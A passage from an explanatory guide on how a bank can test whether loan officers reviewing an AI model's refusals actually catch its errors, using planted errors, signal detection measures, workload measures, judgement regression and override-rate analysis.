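4. Let software decide at random which officers see each file with ten factors and which see it with 40. Every officer should work with both displays, but on different files.
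5. Add a few of these files to the normal queue each day, and make sure that no decision on them reaches a customer.
6. Tell the officers beforehand that the queue contains test files, but wait until the end to tell them which ones they got wrong.

Random assignment prevents the bank from comparing its keenest officers on the new display with everyone else on the old one. Both displays need the same errors because some errors are much harder to find than others. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and only 8% in another. The last step is needed because those participants seemed more alert just after a visible failure, and telling officers about each miss straight away could temporarily improve their results.

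*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing neutral instructions with a request to look for errors. If officers find the wrong income only when the bank asks them to look for a mistake, they have the knowledge and the display they need but don't normally check. If they still miss it when asked, more vigilance would not help them much.

### Separating ability from caution

When an officer reviews refusals, the hit rate H is the share of wrong refusals that she overturns, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct refusals that she overturns.

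Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to this kind of work. The theory combines the two rates into two other measures:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity measures how well the officer can tell wrong refusals from correct ones, and is 0 if she cannot tell them apart. The criterion measures how much evidence she wants before she overturns a refusal. It is positive if she leans towards upholding refusals and negative if she leans towards overturning them.

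Suppose the bank tests two displays and gets these results:

| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.82 |

Officers can tell good refusals from bad ones about equally well with either display. But with display B they are more inclined to uphold refusals, and they miss half of the errors. Redesigning display B to make the facts clearer might therefore be the wrong remedy. The bank could first find out why officers want so much evidence before they overturn a refusal. One possible reason is that they have to write a report each time.

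Which display is better depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does compared with a bad loan. If 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, officers with display A catch 40 of them but also overturn 190 correct refusals. Officers with display B catch 25 and overturn about 48 correct refusals. Display A catches 15 more errors but leads to about 142 more bad loans, so it is worth choosing only if a wrong refusal does at least nine or ten times as much harm as a bad loan. With no review, the bank would make 50 mistakes, fewer than with either display. Display B is better than no review only if a wrong refusal does at least about twice as much harm as a bad loan.

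The best criterion also depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of refusals that are wrong, the officer should overturn a refusal when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong refusal as with a correct one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of refusals are wrong, β is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9. In a test where half of the files contained errors, β would fall to 0.1. An officer with a sensitivity of 1.68 who adjusted perfectly to the error rate would catch 68% of errors in her normal work and 99% in the test, but in the test she would also overturn 70% of the correct refusals. Planted errors therefore have to be rare, or the bank will measure how officers behave when they expect far more errors than usual.

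For the same reason, an officer who leans towards approval may be acting sensibly. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that people should be more willing to report a problem when a warning system signals one, and less willing when it does not. Likewise, an officer whose model is nearly always right should need good evidence to overrule it.

### How many planted errors are enough

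If officers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their measured hit rate is 50%, but the result is very imprecise. When officers catch half of n errors, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range of

0.5 ± 1.96 / [2√(n + 1.96²)]

With 20 planted errors, this comes to 0.5 ± 0.20, or about 30% to 70%, so the bank could not tell whether the review catches most errors or misses most of them. It would need about 92 planted errors to narrow the range to 40% to 60%. It would need roughly 90 for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between displays with true hit rates of 50% and 70%.

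If the bank planted an error in one of every 50 files, an officer who reviews 90 files a day would see fewer than two planted errors a day and need about ten weeks to reach 92. Five officers could reach that total in two weeks, but the result would measure the group's performance and give little information about any one officer. Even for the group, these calculations are somewhat optimistic because they treat every error as an independent trial. An officer who never opens the bank statements will miss every error that only the statements reveal, so her results on those errors are not independent.

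Small tests are also more likely to produce hit rates of 0% or 100%. Z has no finite value at either rate, so the bank could not calculate the sensitivity of an officer who caught all 20 errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a hit rate of 20.5 / 21, or about 98%. The false alarm rate is adjusted in the same way.

### The model alone, the officer alone and both together

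Even with a high hit rate, the officer and the model may not make better decisions together than either would separately. The bank can find out by testing the officer alone, the model alone, and the two together on files with known answers. In this invented example, the model has refused 200 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. Officers working alone also see some applications that the model approved, so they cannot guess its decision.

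| Who decides | Right on 160 correct refusals | Right on 40 wrong refusals | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| Officer alone | 128 | 28 | 78% |
| Officer who sees the model's decision | 152 | 16 | 84% |

The officer and the model do better together than either does alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when a system fails. But officers working alone judged 28 of the wrong refusals correctly, while those who saw the model's decision corrected only 16. The bank discovered this loss only because it also tested officers without the model.

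The test also contains far more errors than the bank's queue. If only 5% of real refusals are wrong, and the officer catches and adds errors at the same rates as in the test, decisions are right 95% of the time with the model alone and about 92% of the time with the officer. The EDPS questions the assumption that people and machines work better together. The law firm Fox Rothschild summarises the reasons in *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), and they include misunderstandings, mistrust and overreliance. The officer may still be worth having if the errors she catches matter more than the ones she adds.

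To find out how the model changed an officer's mind, the bank could ask her to decide first, then show her the model's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts four outcomes when only one of them is right: she can keep a right answer, switch to a wrong one, keep a wrong answer, or switch to a right one. When her first answer matches the model's, the bank can't tell whether she relied on the model, because she may just have agreed with it.

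However, deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so officers who don't do it in their daily work may perform better in the test than they normally do. The bank can avoid this by giving officers separate files to judge without the model, but it then learns only how the model changes their average performance.

### A difference that accuracy did not reveal

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory to compare ways of presenting AI help. They recruited 320 people online in the UK and analysed results from 290. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present, and some words misleadingly suggested one. Participants had ten practice trials with feedback, then ten without.

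One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation prepared with GPT-4, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth, "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, similar to Miller's earlier Evaluative AI approach. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation accepted themes on less evidence than people without AI. Their criterion, which measures how much evidence people require, was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tool. In the hypothesis-driven group, it was only 0.09 lower, which was not significant.

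Participants without AI were very cautious, with a baseline criterion of 1.16, so a fall of 0.34 still left people cautious on average. If sensitivity were 1, that fall would raise the share of real themes people found from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accepted from 5% to 9%. A test that counted only correct answers could easily miss this change, but in a fraud investigation it would lead investigators to accuse nearly twice as many innocent people.

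Benk and Miller call the change a hidden bias, but it may be partly reasonable, since people should need less evidence of their own when a fairly reliable adviser agrees with them. The hypothesis-driven group kept a steadier standard but averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

A hit in this study meant finding a theme, not catching one of the AI's mistakes, so the results do not show which design would help an officer overturn more bad refusals. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but shifted their criterion just as much. All the participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about a lender with 20 years' experience, but it suggests that the bank should calculate both sensitivity and criterion for its senior staff too.

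### Measuring the load on the officer

When a longer file lowers the hit rate, the bank will want to know whether officers had too much to think about. The easiest measure is a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which asks people to rate such things as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration after they finish a task. It is inexpensive, but people can report only the effort they noticed and still remember.

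A second task can measure load as people work. They respond to a simple signal every few seconds, and their responses slow down when the main task takes more of their attention. This method needs some equipment, and the signals would be a nuisance in a bank, so it suits a short trial of a new display better than everyday monitoring.

Physiological measures, such as brain activity, eye movements and heart rate, can also be taken during the task, but they can be expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise. Dissanayake and colleagues found that neither heart and breathing measurements from a watch nor eye movements reliably distinguished the defects that people fixed from those they missed. The heart and breathing signals declined over the session, perhaps because participants were getting used to the laboratory. The researchers could not use the pulse readings from their smart glasses.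 Zhang's EEG recordings did better at separating hard images from easy ones, but few banks could have their officers wear electrodes.

A questionnaire and a second task can give different measures of cognitive load. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 students, all novice programmers, to read six short pieces of code. The students could use Google's Gemini on a second screen for three of the pieces. After each piece, they answered four questions about the code without AI. While they worked, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button on their thumb as soon as they felt it.

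White and colleagues found that students' response times on button presses were 11.2% longer with AI, but their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX did not change significantly. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, because typing would have physically slowed the button presses. Response times were 12.7% longer while students read the code, and still 6.9% longer during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. The researchers think students had to manage the AI as well as understand the code, and may have understood the code less well.

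The extra load may not have been harmful, since people also respond more slowly when they are thinking harder about the main task. Average scores were almost identical, 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but they were so high that there was little room for a benefit to show. The study had 20 students, so the questionnaire may also have missed a small difference in how hard the work felt. Professional developers who use AI inside their usual software might have less trouble managing it. The study gives the bank good reason not to rely on the questionnaire alone, but it doesn't show that AI makes reviewers miss more errors.

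The hit rate and the load are most informative together. If officers catch fewer errors with 40 factors, slower responses to the signal may mean they are overloaded. If they respond as quickly as before, they may have stopped reading most of the file, and shortening it would only partly fix the problem.

### Finding out which factors an officer uses

Planted errors show whether officers catch mistakes, but not always why they catch or miss them. An officer may say she allows for seasonal work when she does not. Regression on her past judgements can estimate which factors affect her decisions.

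The bank asks her to rate the chance of repayment from 0 to 100 for a few hundred files. Software then searches for the weights that come closest to reproducing her ratings, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the result for one officer might be

rating = 80 − 15 × (missed payment) − 20 × (fall in income) + 2 × (seasonal trade) + 18 × (fall in income × seasonal trade)

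The officer would rate a clerk whose income had fallen at 60, and a roofer with the same fall at 80 − 20 + 2 + 18 = 80. A second officer with the same weights, except for a 0 in place of the 18, would rate the roofer at 62. The bank would then know that the second officer counts a normal winter drop in income against him, whatever she says about her method. In the lens model, how closely the weights fit an officer's ratings measures her consistency.

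The bank needs many more judgements than factors. A formula for 40 factors has 41 numbers to estimate, including the starting value, so countless sets of weights would fit 40 judgements perfectly. In work on livestock judges, Beckstead showed that small samples and overlapping factors can also make an expert seem to use fewer factors than she does. It is more practical to test a handful of factors, using made-up files in which they vary independently.

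The bank may want to know whether an officer weighs the facts or copies the model's score. Her ratings could look much the same either way, because the model calculates the score from the same facts. To tell the difference, the bank can raise or lower the displayed score by 40 points at random in test files. If her ratings rise and fall with these changes, she is relying on the score itself; otherwise, she is probably judging the facts.

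Regression describes the pattern in an officer's decisions but doesn't show how she reached them. An officer who checks only for missed payments, and refuses everyone who has one, might produce weights much like those of an officer who considers the whole file. To tell them apart, the bank again needs files in which the factors conflict.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

Banks already record how often officers overturn the model, and the ICO's guidance asks organisations to log these overrides with reasons. The log is useful, but the rate by itself reveals little. It is a mixture of hits and false alarms:

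override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong. An officer who overturns one refusal in ten at random has an override rate of 10% but is useless as a safeguard. A very good officer, who catches 86% of the wrong refusals and overturns 6% of the correct ones, has the same override rate, since 0.05 × 0.86 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.10.

The override rate also changes when the model does. Suppose an officer always catches 80% of wrong refusals and overturns 5% of correct ones. If the developers reduce the share of refusals that are wrong from 10% to 2%, her override rate falls from 12.5% to 6.5%, even though she is as careful as before. The rising approval rates among GitHub's code reviewers are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO has warned reviewers against "routinely"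 applying automated recommendations, but a high rate of agreement is only a reason to investigate whether they are doing so.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. An officer who closes a 40-page file in 20 seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Counting keystrokes would have been misleading in Dissanayake's experiment, because people spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they failed to fix one. They may have been reading or thinking during that time.

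The bank can also learn from errors that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a set of proposed measures for companies that use AI in their own research, recommends recording how people reviewed each sampled output, what defects it had, how serious they were and how long it took to discover them. The bank could record the same details for successful appeals. Many refused applicants never appeal, so a short list of known errors does not prove that officers catch nearly all errors. But if appeals reveal a mistake that the bank had not thought of, such as ignoring a roofer's signed contract, it can add that mistake to the next round of planted errors.
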